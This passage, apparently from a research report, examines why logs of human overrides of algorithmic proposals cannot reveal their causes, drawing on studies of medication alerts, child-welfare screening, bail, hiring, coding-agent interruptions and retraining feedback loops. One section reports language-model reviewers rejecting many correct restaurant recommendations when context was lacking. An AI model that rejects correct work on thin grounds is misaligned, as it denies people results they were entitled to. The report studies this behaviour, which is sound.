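The other two thirds shared a label but had several causes. In one system error, the software matched an allergy record for heparin to an order for potassium chloride because both products contained saline. Other alerts didn't account for a patient's dialysis, which changes the right dose, or for the hospital's own dosing protocols. Rehr and colleagues suggest improvements for each of these, but an engineer couldn't have known which one to make from the menu entry alone.

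A few studies identify a misplaced limit or a badly timed alert. In the study by Cho and colleagues, most of the appropriate overrides occurred when a patient's kidney function had briefly dipped below the threshold for a drug, such as 50 mL per minute for the diabetes drug metformin. The measurement was correct, but the alert fired after a single low reading, which would not have happened under a rule that required a lasting decline. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that tells physicians to check a patient's home medications. The alert fires when physicians open the form before the pharmacist has finished with it, so they have to dismiss the alert even if they agree with its advice.

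*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) separated incorrect alerts from irrelevant ones better than most studies. At a German university hospital, two pharmacists checked whether each of 647 alerts for 160 patients was medically correct and whether it mattered for that patient. They found that 112 alerts (17.3%) were incorrect, 430 were correct but irrelevant, and only 105 were both correct and relevant. A typical irrelevant alert warned that two blood-pressure drugs together can raise potassium, although the patient's potassium was normal.

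Fixing the 112 wrong alerts means correcting the database, while fixing the 430 irrelevant ones requires software that takes account of the individual patient. Bauer and colleagues assessed the alerts rather than the doctors' responses to them, so their figures show why doctors would have good grounds to override, but not whether they overrode for those reasons. Doctors at the hospital weren't hostile to advice in general, since they accepted 225 of the 244 changes that pharmacists proposed on ward rounds.

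### Child maltreatment screening

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible child maltreatment needs an investigation. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that a model calculates from county records. The score estimates the risk that a child will be placed outside the home or be the subject of another report. If the score for placement reaches 18, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without investigating.

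After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had set some of the model's inputs to zero, so workers had seen wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 and exclude those the county was legally required to investigate.

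The workers followed the tool less often when its score was wrong. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all cases the system flagged for mandatory investigation, but 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They investigated cases that warranted the flag at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

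Investigators' findings support the call workers' decisions. After investigating cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, investigators opened a case or offered services in more than half of those with an underestimated score, and in 15% of the others. This check is useful but limited, because investigators visited only families that a call worker had selected, and their decisions were human judgements too.

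A worker who ignored the score completely and relied on the phone call would produce much the same pattern, because the underestimated cases really were riskier. De-Arteaga and colleagues can rule out that workers ignored the scores completely, since decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced. But they can't show whether a worker noticed that a score was wrong or just heard something alarming on the phone. They also found little sign that workers corrected for overestimated scores, except at the top of the scale.

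The researchers could isolate faulty inputs as a cause of overrides because they could recalculate the scores. They had no similar way to distinguish overrides caused by missing context from those caused by a different threshold or a worker's mistake. The "proper" score is also only what the model would have estimated with the right inputs, not the true risk to a child.

After talking to county staff, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers did well because they could still look up the records themselves. When the model received zeros for a family's history, the correct history was available on another screen. The workers had also learned the job before the score was introduced.

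### Bail and hiring

Two economics papers reach a much more negative conclusion about overrides. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had started to test applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available. The researchers measured how often managers made such exceptions and how long their recruits stayed in the job.

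Given similar pools of applicants, managers who made more exceptions to the test hired people who left sooner. If these managers had known something useful that the test missed, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires. The result suggests that many of the exceptions came from bias or mistakes. Some managers may have wanted a quality other than long tenure, so length of stay alone can't show that every exception was wrong. The method also measures a manager's overall pattern and can't identify the reason for any single exception.

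Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Courts learn whether a defendant misbehaves on release only if a judge releases them, which is called the selective labels problem. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants on average, but they released different shares of them. The researchers used these differences to help estimate what the detained defendants would have done if released.

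They then compared the judges' decisions with what the algorithm would have achieved. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than if they had overridden at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Those judges seemed to make better use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and were less prone to overreact to striking events. So some overrides reflected facts the algorithm lacked and many reflected the judges' mistakes, but the study shows which judges tended to override well, not which individual overrides were right.

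Judges' overrides can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the tool made racial disparities worse.

### Why users interrupt coding agents

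Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software for a user, who can interrupt it at any point. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its Claude model to analyze a sample of 500,000 interruptions, along with the surrounding work, and group the reasons for them. The last column below relates each group to the causes in the refund example.

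| Reason for the interruption | Share | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Missing context or system error |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | System error, or a technical delay |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No fault |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% | No fault |
| To change the requirements | 5% | The user's goal changed |

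The largest group, at 32%, combines the two causes that an engineer would most want to separate. It includes cases where Claude lacked a fact, such as when a user stops it to explain that the tests are in another folder, and cases where Claude made an error with the facts it had, such as writing a loop that never ends.

At least 19% of the interruptions had little to do with the quality of the agent's work. In these cases, the user had enough help, wanted to take over or had a new goal. The five groups add up to only 68%, and Anthropic says its list isn't exhaustive. Privacy rules prevented its staff from inspecting the sessions by hand, although they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. Nobody assessed whether the users were right to interrupt.

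The rate of interruptions also reflects how people supervise. New users interrupt about 5% of Claude's turns and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users let Claude act without approving each step in more than 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users, so they have more opportunities to step in while it is running. They may also set harder tasks. Their higher interruption rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they get worse work.

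### When the reviewer is another AI system

Some organisations have one language model check another's work, and researchers can control what the checking model sees. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria, such as low prices and good food. The recommendation was either right or broke one of the criteria. Each model read customer reviews of the candidate restaurants, then accepted or rejected the recommendation.

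Each customer review included the restaurant's name in half of the trials but not in the other half, where a reviewing model might not know which restaurant a complaint was about. The models caught nearly every bad recommendation in both conditions, but they also rejected many good ones. Out of about 1,140 good recommendations in each condition, they rejected 342 with the names and 592 without them.

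Two language models, one of which was also among the five reviewers, sorted the reasons the reviewing models gave, and people checked a sample. When the reviewing models did not have the names, the reason given for about 60% of the wrongful rejections was difficulty telling which restaurant a customer review described. In these cases the recommendation was fine but the reviewer lacked context, whereas usually the system making the recommendation lacks it.

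With the names in place, that reason disappeared. It had accounted for about 355 of the 592 rejections (60%), yet the total fell by only 250. Meanwhile, rejections on the grounds that no customer review positively confirmed a criterion rose from about 65 to about 165. In effect, about 100 rejections of good recommendations had moved from one stated reason to another. It is therefore risky to treat a stated reason as the cause of a rejection, even when the reason is accurate.

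Chen and colleagues also varied the assistant's account of how it had checked its recommendation. Longer accounts made three of the five models more likely to reject the recommendation. In the condition without names, one of these three rejected 58% of good recommendations that had no account and 96% of those with the most elaborate one. The other two models, both made by Anthropic, changed much less. The study used only 19 restaurant tasks and five models, so it's hard to say what made the difference, and Chen and colleagues didn't test human reviewers on the same tasks.

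### When overrides improve decisions

Overrides look so good in some hospitals and so poor in courtrooms partly because an override can only be right if the proposal was wrong. A reviewer might override 60% of wrong proposals and 20% of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, the reviewer makes 300 good overrides and 100 bad ones, so 75% are right. If only 50 are wrong, the same reviewer, with the same ability to tell right proposals from wrong ones, makes 30 good overrides and 190 bad ones, so 14% are right.

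Medication alerts are often much closer to the first case, or well beyond it. In Seoul, 93% of alerts were irrelevant, so an override was unlikely to be wrong. As a system improves, overrides from the same reviewers will therefore become less reliable, and engineers who keep learning from them at the same rate will take in more and more mistakes.

How often overrides are right also depends on what reviewers know and whether they can check it. The share of wrong proposals can't be the whole explanation, because most judges' overrides did no better than chance. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people tend to be better at diagnosing something already there than at predicting what someone will do. This helps explain the failures in bail and hiring, where reviewers had to forecast behaviour and could be swayed by a striking detail or an impression from a brief meeting.

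Child maltreatment screening also involves forecasting, yet workers there often corrected the tool. They may have been able to do so because they had information that the model lacked, including what was said on the phone call and a correct family history that the tool had failed to read. A doctor who knows that a patient is on dialysis, or a programmer who knows where the tests are, has a similar advantage.

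Access to the facts may not be enough if people lose the habit of checking them. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether call workers hired after the tool was introduced, who had never made decisions without a score, would catch its errors as well as earlier hires did.

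## Why the override log alone cannot show the cause

An engineer can't work out the reviewers' reasons from the override log alone, because reviewers who behave very differently can leave identical logs, even when their overrides call for different repairs.

### Three worlds with the same log

In each of three imagined worlds, the shop's system proposes to refuse 1,000 refund claims. The system cannot distinguish between the claims and gives each a 60% chance of being false. That estimate is right, so 400 of the customers deserve a refund. Ten reviewers each receive 100 claims at random. Together they confirm 700 refusals and reverse 300.

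In the informed world, the reviewers can read phone notes that the system doesn't receive. They pay the customers whose notes mention a fault, and 95% of those customers deserve the money.

In the pressured scenario, the reviewers have a long queue and many angry callers. They give in at random, whether or not the claim is honest.

The system refuses claims with more than a 50% chance of being false. In the divided world, three of the ten reviewers would refuse only claims above 70%, so they reverse every refusal they see. The other seven confirm every one of theirs.

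| | Informed | Pressured | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals reversed | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Reversals the customer deserved | 285 | 120 | 120 |
| Confirmed refusals that were unjust | 115 | 280 | 280 |
| Reversals per reviewer, out of 100 | About 30 | About 30 | 100 for three reviewers, 0 for seven |
| Right update | Give the system the phone notes | Leave the model alone and relieve the pressure | Settle on one limit for everyone |

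In the informed world, the phone notes would help a lot. The system would be wrong 400 times if it refused all 1,000 claims, but only 130 times if it paid the 300 claims with a telling note and refused the rest (15 false claims paid and 115 honest ones refused). In the pressured world, the model has nothing to learn because the reversals are unrelated to the claims. In the divided world, the model's estimate is fine, and the managers have to decide how much doubt they will tolerate. If they choose 70%, the engineer should move the system's limit. If they choose 50%, the three lenient reviewers need to be stricter.

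The log alone provides no basis for choosing among these updates, because in all three worlds the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same difference of ln(700/300), or about 0.85, in favour of refusal.

Outcomes distinguish the informed world from the other two. Suppose the courier eventually establishes the truth about all 1,000 claims. The shop would find that 95% of the reversals were deserved in the informed world, but only 40% in the other two, which is the share of honest claims overall.

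We can distinguish the pressured world from the divided one by checking which reviewer made each reversal, but not by looking at outcomes. If ten reviewers each saw 100 refusals and had a 30% chance of reversing each one, most would make between about 21 and 39 reversals. In the divided world, three reviewers would make 100 reversals each and the other seven would make none.

This works only because the shop assigns claims at random. If the three reviewers handled all the business customers, they might be reversing every refusal because of the contract that promises those customers a refund. Even with random assignment, a lenient reviewer with a 70% limit looks the same on these claims as a careless one who pays everybody without reading. To tell them apart, the shop would have to look at claims that the system rates as more doubtful. At an estimate of 85%, for example, the lenient reviewer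 would confirm the refusal, while the careless one would still pay.

### Why behaviour does not reveal goals

A record of what reviewers do, however detailed, cannot settle what they want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Their result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would not help.

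They then model the person as two parts. The reward function, *R*, gives a number for how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, is everything that turns those values into behaviour, including the person's biases and slips. A planner and a reward function fit the behaviour *π* when *p*(*R*) = *π*.

Their first theorem is that any reward function can fit any behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces *π*.

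When a machine acts on its guess about someone's goals, its regret is the gap between how well it serves the person's real goals and the best it could have done. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, some goal that fits the person's behaviour would make its regret at least half of the worst possible.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes a thing. Take a reviewer who pays customers with a telling phone note and now and then misreads a date. The sensible explanation is that she wants honest customers to get their money and sometimes slips. But three absurd explanations fit just as well:

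- She wants nothing, and follows a fixed routine that happens to produce these decisions.
- She wants exactly the decisions she made, slips included, and always gets what she wants.
- She wants to avoid exactly the decisions she made, and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

The absurd explanations are also almost as short as possible. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour can be run together to reproduce it, so no explanation can be much shorter than a plain description of what she does. Each absurd explanation is that description plus a few lines of program. The sensible explanation also has to specify her biases, such as how much more often she misreads dates late in the day. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes it longer than the absurd ones, but they don't prove it.

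A related result doesn't need the conjecture. Take the sensible explanation and reverse both parts, so that the reviewer wants honest customers to lose their money but is so bad at cheating them that she usually pays. This fits her behaviour perfectly, and it costs only a couple of minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. (All of this assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character.)

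### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the argument would also count against relying on simplicity in physics. A physicist could split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways, yet a preference for simplicity has worked very well there. If a reviewer's brain really does work by applying a planner to a goal, the shortest description of her behaviour might include that planner and that goal. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as the absurd ones.

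This is a good objection to the conjecture, but choosing the simplest explanation still wouldn't work as a method. If the explanations were equally simple, simplicity wouldn't pick out the sensible one, and the reversed version would still be about as short. It's also far from obvious that brains contain anything as tidy as a reward function.

People do work out each other's goals and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what it is sensible to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that people can't have learned them from observation alone. The assumptions don't always match, either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

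Asking the reviewer what she wanted would help, but people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

A refund shop can safely rule out extreme explanations, such as reviewers who are trying to cheat honest customers and failing. But two ordinary explanations can fit the same decision. A reviewer who pays a doubtful claim may have misjudged the risk, or she may have judged it correctly and minded it less than the shop does. An engineer can't choose between these without making an assumption, and the usual training methods already contain one. When the ten reviewers are cleanly divided over the limit, for example, the Bradley-Terry formula treats them as if they all shared one preference and expressed it unreliably.

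Some ambiguity remains even if we know how a reviewer chooses. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers models in which the log odds of one choice over another equal the difference in their total value to the person, now and later. That total depends on both what the person wants and what she expects to happen. A reviewer may pay a claim because she believes the customer, or because she expects a refusal to bring weeks of complaints. Researchers can sometimes recover a person's beliefs if they know her goal, as with a player serving to win a game. Or they can assume that her beliefs are accurate and use her choices to study her goal.

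The cause of an override is also harder to infer because many people give extra weight to the immediate future. A reviewer might, for example, pay a claim to end an unpleasant phone call. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that such a person's behaviour alone generally doesn't provide enough information about their goals to determine which policy would serve them best.

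### Outcomes for only one of the two decisions

The outcomes identified the informed world only because the courier checked all 1,000 claims. If the courier had investigated only the claims the shop paid, the shop in the informed world would have learned that 285 of the 300 customers it paid were honest, but nothing about the 700 it refused.

The shop would see the same thing if reviewers reversed refusals at random and 95% of all claims were honest. In that case, the system's estimate would be badly wrong, the shop would have turned away about 665 honest customers instead of 115, and the right update would be to correct the model. From the paid claims alone, the shop could conclude only that between 28.5% and 98.5% of the 1,000 claims were honest.

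An override log has the selective labels problem, which also arises in bail cases, where nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) looks for ways to compare people with algorithms despite this problem. The judge may have noticed things in the courtroom that never reach the file, so released and detained defendants can differ even when their files match. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the difficulty that the data for judging a new system come from the same decisions the system is supposed to improve.

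A common shortcut is to assume that, among cases with the same file, the decision is unrelated to the outcome. In bail data, for example, an engineer could then use released defendants to estimate what detained ones would have done. This would work in the pressured world, where paid claims are a fair sample of all claims, but in the informed world it would lead the shop to conclude that 95% of its refusals were unjust. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring what decision-makers know beyond the file produces inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

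The shortcut also requires that every kind of case has some chance of being decided either way. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is rarely realistic, because some cases are so clear that people always decide them the same way. If judges detain everyone who has fled the country before, the court's data will include no released defendants of that kind, however many years it covers. The method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs both conditions to give exact answers. When the decision-maker has unrecorded information, it can give only a range.

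### Using differences between judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of the problem with a method they call contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and a stricter judge releases 800 of 1,000 similar defendants. Of the strict judge's 800, 100 fail to return to court. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 by predicted risk and removes the 100 ranked highest. This leaves 800, the same number that the strict judge released, and the court knows whether each of them returned. If 80 did not, fewer people failed to return in the algorithm's group than in the strict judge's.

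The comparison doesn't require guessing what a detained defendant would have done, but it can only add detentions to those the lenient judge ordered. The algorithm might have released some of the 100 people whom that judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. So the 80 is partly due to the lenient judge, who had already detained some defendants for reasons that may not have been in the algorithm's data.

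Jon Kleinberg and colleagues also used the random assignment of judges in their 2018 comparison of New York City's judges with an algorithm. They warned of "omitted payoffs bias", which arises when, for instance, the algorithm predicts missed hearings but the judge also worries about violence.

A better result for the algorithm therefore doesn't prove that the judge misjudged the risk. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, argues that the comparison by Kleinberg and colleagues supports conclusions about judges' decision-making only under three assumptions. These are that each judge weighs the two possible errors the same way for every kind of defendant, that all judges weigh them alike, and that judges don't differ in what they know beyond the file.

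### When decisions and outcomes reveal a mistake

Rambachan asks what can be learned with weaker assumptions. In his main model, a judge can err by detaining someone who would have returned to court or by releasing someone who won't. The judge estimates the defendant's risk from the file and any private information, and detains the defendant if the estimate exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much the judge minds each error. Researchers know neither the private information nor the threshold.

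Rambachan then tests whether any combination of threshold and private information could justify the judge's decisions if the judge's estimates were accurate on average. If none could, he concludes that the judge makes systematic prediction mistakes.

Without more assumptions, researchers can nearly always explain a judge's decisions without concluding that the judge made a mistake. Perhaps every detained defendant would have fled, and the judge somehow knew it. Or perhaps the judge applies a different threshold to each kind of defendant, and is stricter with burglars than with the young. To find a mistake, researchers have to limit both kinds of explanation.

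Random assignment limits the possible number of defendants who would fail to return if all were released. Suppose two judges are each randomly assigned 1,000 defendants who have never missed a hearing. The lenient judge releases 950, and 100 of them fail to return. If the 50 detained defendants had also been released, the total failing to return would have been between 100 and 150.

The strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 60 of those released fail to return. If between 100 and 150 of the 1,000 would fail to return if released, then between 40 and 90 of the 300 detained defendants would have done so, a rate of 13% to 30%. The lenient judge's releases therefore limit how high this unobserved rate could be. This works even if the two judges have different private information and different thresholds, as long as their defendants are similar.

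Suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants who have missed a hearing before, and 40% of them fail to return. The judge has detained others whose average risk is at most 30%. If the judge's estimates were accurate on average, some of those released must have seemed at least 40% risky, and some of those detained at most 30% risky. No single risk threshold could produce both decisions, whatever the judge noticed in the courtroom. The judge would have done better to detain a few more from the riskier group and release a few more from the safer one.

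This conclusion relies on what economists call an exclusion restriction, here the assumption that a past missed hearing affects the judge's estimate of risk but not the threshold. If the judge thinks that people with chaotic lives deserve more patience, the threshold for them may be 50%, which would make the two decisions consistent. The data can't rule this out. Rambachan suggests that researchers justify the restriction by established practice or by what should matter under the law, or that they report how their results change under different restrictions. A company reviewing its own overrides has an advantage because it can decide which facts its reviewers may use to set the threshold. If a reviewer's decisions then fail the test, the reviewer either misjudged the risk or used a threshold the company doesn't allow.

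Rambachan applied the test to New York City judges from 2008 to 2013 and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes about who would fail to appear. These judges' risk estimates seemed to differ too little between low-risk and high-risk defendants. The 20% is a minimum because a judge can pass the test and still make mistakes it can't detect. The test applies to a judge's pattern of decisions across groups of defendants, so it can't show that any one defendant should have been released.

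### What kinds of information narrow the possibilities

Each kind of extra information excludes some explanations of an override and leaves others standing.

| Added information | What it helps to distinguish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes after both approvals and overrides | Well-judged overrides from arbitrary ones | Whether the system lacked a fact or misused one it had |
| The exact input the system received | Missing context from system error | Whether the reviewer relied on the missing fact |
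| Reviewer identity, with cases assigned at random | A cause that all reviewers share from one person's limit or habit | Whose limit is right |
| Responses at different levels of estimated risk | A laxer limit from indiscriminate reversals | Whether the reviewer's estimates match the system's |
| Rules in force on the day | A company rule from a judgement about the case | Rules that nobody wrote down |
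| Workload at the time | Pressure from considered disagreement | Whether a hurried decision was wrong |
| The reviewer's stated reason | Causes that leave the same trace everywhere else | Whether the stated reason was the real one |

Some of these records are useful only in combination. In the informed world, outcomes would show that the reversals were mostly right, but an engineer would still need the system's input to discover that it never received the phone notes. If it had received the notes and ignored them, the log and the outcomes would be the same, but the repair would be to retrain the model.

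## What rejections wrongly teach

A training method treats a rejection as evidence against the proposal unless engineers have identified the rejection's cause. If the proposal was right, the system learns a false lesson, which depends on why the reviewer rejected the proposal.

### Correct treatments that clinicians can't start

Singh and colleagues imagine a system that proposes starting the heart-failure drug to 50 primary-care clinicians. The drug is right for these patients, but 35 clinicians reject it and refer the patient to a cardiologist because they have never started anyone on it. The other 15 approve. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these responses into a score difference of ln(15/35), or about −0.85. The result is suppression bias, in which the system ranks the drug below referral and stops proposing it.

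These figures are illustrative, not measured. Singh and colleagues say that recommendations gradually disappeared in the live deployment behind their work because clinicians who lacked the skill to carry them out rejected them, but they give no data on how often this happened.

In another illustration, experienced internists reject the drug 15% of the time and early-career nurse practitioners reject it 80% of the time. A clinic that collects 40 responses from internists and 10 from new nurse practitioners would average 36 approvals and 14 rejections, for a score difference of +0.94. A second clinic with those response counts reversed would average 16.5 approvals and 33.5 rejections, for a difference of −0.71. The patients could be identical at both clinics, so the score mostly reflects who works there. The system would also stop proposing the drug at the second clinic, where staff probably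 need the prompt more.

If nobody at the second clinic can start the drug safely, a referral may be the best action available that day. But the score doesn't show whether the drug is worse than a referral or the staff can't start it yet, and only the second explanation would lead the clinic to train anyone. Giving more weight to experienced clinicians' responses could prevent this error if those clinicians are right about the drug.

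### False generalisation from a missing fact

Missing context can mislead a system even if every reviewer decides correctly. Suppose the refund system proposes to refuse 80 claims that look identical in its records. Twenty of the customers had phoned to report a fault, so the reviewers refund those 20 and confirm the other 60 refusals. A model trained on these decisions learns that a claim of this kind deserves a refund 25% of the time.

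Suppose the shop thinks that turning away an honest customer is four times as bad as paying a false claim. It should then pay any claim with more than a 20% chance of deserving a refund. With that cut-off, the system pays all 80 claims, 60 of them wrongly. With a 30% cut-off, it would refuse them all, 20 of them wrongly. No cut-off can reproduce what the reviewers did, because the system receives the same input for all 80 claims.

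The 25% is an accurate average. If the system had to decide alone, paying everyone would even be the better choice by the shop's own standards, since 60 false payments do less damage than 20 unjust refusals that each count four times as much. But a system that relies on this average is replacing reviewers who had made no mistakes. This can easily happen if the shop checks proposed refusals but lets proposed payments go straight through, because the 80 claims then no longer reach anyone who knows about the phone calls.

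The lesson can also become outdated. If all 20 calls were about one faulty batch of kettles, the shop will eventually sell out of that batch, but the model will keep predicting that a quarter of similar claims are honest until enough new decisions change the average.

### Limits and rules learned as patterns

When reviewers disagree with a system's threshold for rejecting claims, retraining on their overrides can make a correct probability estimate wrong. Suppose reviewers pay every claim that has a 50% to 60% chance of being false because they tolerate more doubt than the system does. Of 100 claims estimated at 55%, 55 are false, but reviewers pay all 100. If an engineer treats those payments as corrected labels, the model learns that such claims are almost never false.

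The retraining would look like a success because the system's proposals would then match the reviewers' decisions. But if the shop also uses the estimates to set money aside for fraud, it will set aside almost nothing for 55 false claims. Moving the limit to 60% would have produced the same proposals and left the estimates unchanged.

A hidden rule causes a different problem, because the model can learn from any features that correlate with the rule. Suppose the system records the size of each order but not whether the shop's refund contract for business customers covers it. The system proposes 1,000 refusals, and reviewers reverse the 100 refusals for orders the contract covers.

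| Orders | Proposed refusals | Covered by the contract | Refund rate learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Small | 900 | 20 | About 2% |

If the retrained system pays whenever the refund rate is above 50%, it will pay for every large order and refuse every small one. It will wrongly pay 20 customers without a contract and wrongly refuse 20 with one, making 40 errors instead of 100. The new model would therefore do better in a test on recent cases.

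When the contract ends, none of these customers has a right to a refund, and the model wrongly refunds all 100 large orders. The old model would have correctly refused those refunds. If the shop keeps its old records in the training data, reviewers must refuse 61 more claims for large orders before the learned refund rate falls below 50%.

Clinics face the same problem when payment contracts add, drop or redefine quality measures. Singh and colleagues warn that a reward model trained under the old terms becomes outdated, but leave open how much of the old data a clinic could still use.

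### Prevented harm that looks like a false alarm

Engineers who distrust reviewers' responses could train the system on outcomes instead, but outcomes can also mislead, especially when staff act on a proposal and it works.

Suppose a hospital's system raises alerts for 100 patients who may deteriorate, and 40 of them would come to harm without extra treatment. Staff prevent 30 of those harms, so the records show that 10 of the 100 patients were harmed. A model trained on these records will estimate a 10% risk for such patients, although their risk without extra treatment was 40%. If the alert threshold is 20%, the system will stop raising alerts for them. Unless staff notice the danger without an alert, 40 of the next 100 such patients will come to harm.

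The same records can also make good overrides look worthless. The staff might have acted on 60 of the alerts and overridden the other 40:

| Response | Alerts | True alerts | Harms prevented | Harms recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on | 60 | 36 | 30 | 6 (10%) |
| Overridden | 40 | 4 | 0 | 4 (10%) |

These staff were very good at picking out the true alerts, which made up 60% of the alerts they acted on and 10% of those they overrode. But recorded harm was 10% in both groups, so an engineer who looked only at outcomes would conclude that the staff's judgement added nothing.

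Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the effect of retraining on such records, using data from 130,000 patients in two large hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods and used the first to train a model to predict death. They then simulated the model's use in the next period by relabeling some of the deaths it had correctly predicted as survivals, and retrained it on the altered data.

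When true alerts prevented death only 5% of the time, a single retraining cut specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model correctly raises no alarm, from 0.44 to 0.27. False alarms therefore rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. The researchers set the alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths, and a model that has got worse at ranking patients must raise more false alarms to catch that many.

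Prevented harm may not explain all of this drop. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe, and that those patients would die. In a group of 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die, the 5% rate changes four or five deaths to survivals, and neglect changes about four survivals to deaths, so neglect may account for nearly half of the altered records. The deaths from neglect are also particularly hard for a model to learn from, because the patients looked healthy.

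A study based on a system in actual use found a much smaller loss. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch since 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to choose realistic settings for a retraining simulation.

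The setting closest to what they observed gave each alert a 10% chance of saving the patient. There, each retraining reduced the model's AUC by less than 2%, although the losses added up. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't.) In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, with alerts half as likely to prevent the outcome, AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining. The two studies used different models and outcomes, but the gap is a good reason not to treat either figure as typical.

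One model's success can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts kidney injury, which can lead to death. They then trained a second model to predict death, using data from the period when the first was in use. If acting on the first model's prediction prevents a kidney injury, it may also prevent a death, so the second model is trained on a patient who looked high-risk but survived. The second model's performance fell even though it had never been used itself.

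Replacing an old score with a new version creates a similar difficulty. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, found that the new score is miscalibrated if people already intervene because of the old one. This affects live systems. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a new version of a Scottish score and notes that family doctors already see the previous version and may act on it.

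### What happens when the wrong prediction comes true

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), a model wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die. The clinicians trust it and switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The record now seems to confirm the prediction, and the next version of the model learns from that record.

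In the worst case, clinicians never treat patients the model predicts will die, and all of those patients die. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die even with treatment. A model with a 20% false alarm rate would wrongly flag 180 of the other 900. The records would then show 280 deaths, and the model's 180 errors would count as correct predictions.

Adam and colleagues simulated repeated updates to a model using about 31,000 intensive-care records. When clinicians always followed the model, its false alarm rate rose with each update. The rate rose considerably more slowly when they followed it only part of the time. In one test, AUC stayed stable despite the rise in false alarms, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the right order as it moved more of them above the alarm threshold. A hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed the problem.

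A model that the researchers trained on records from 1996 and 1997 and never updated did better than one they kept retraining on the altered data, contrary to the usual advice to keep models up to date. When the data was clean, the retrained model did better. Refitting on only the most recent year was one of the worst methods because recent records contain the most contamination, although earlier research on clean data had recommended it.

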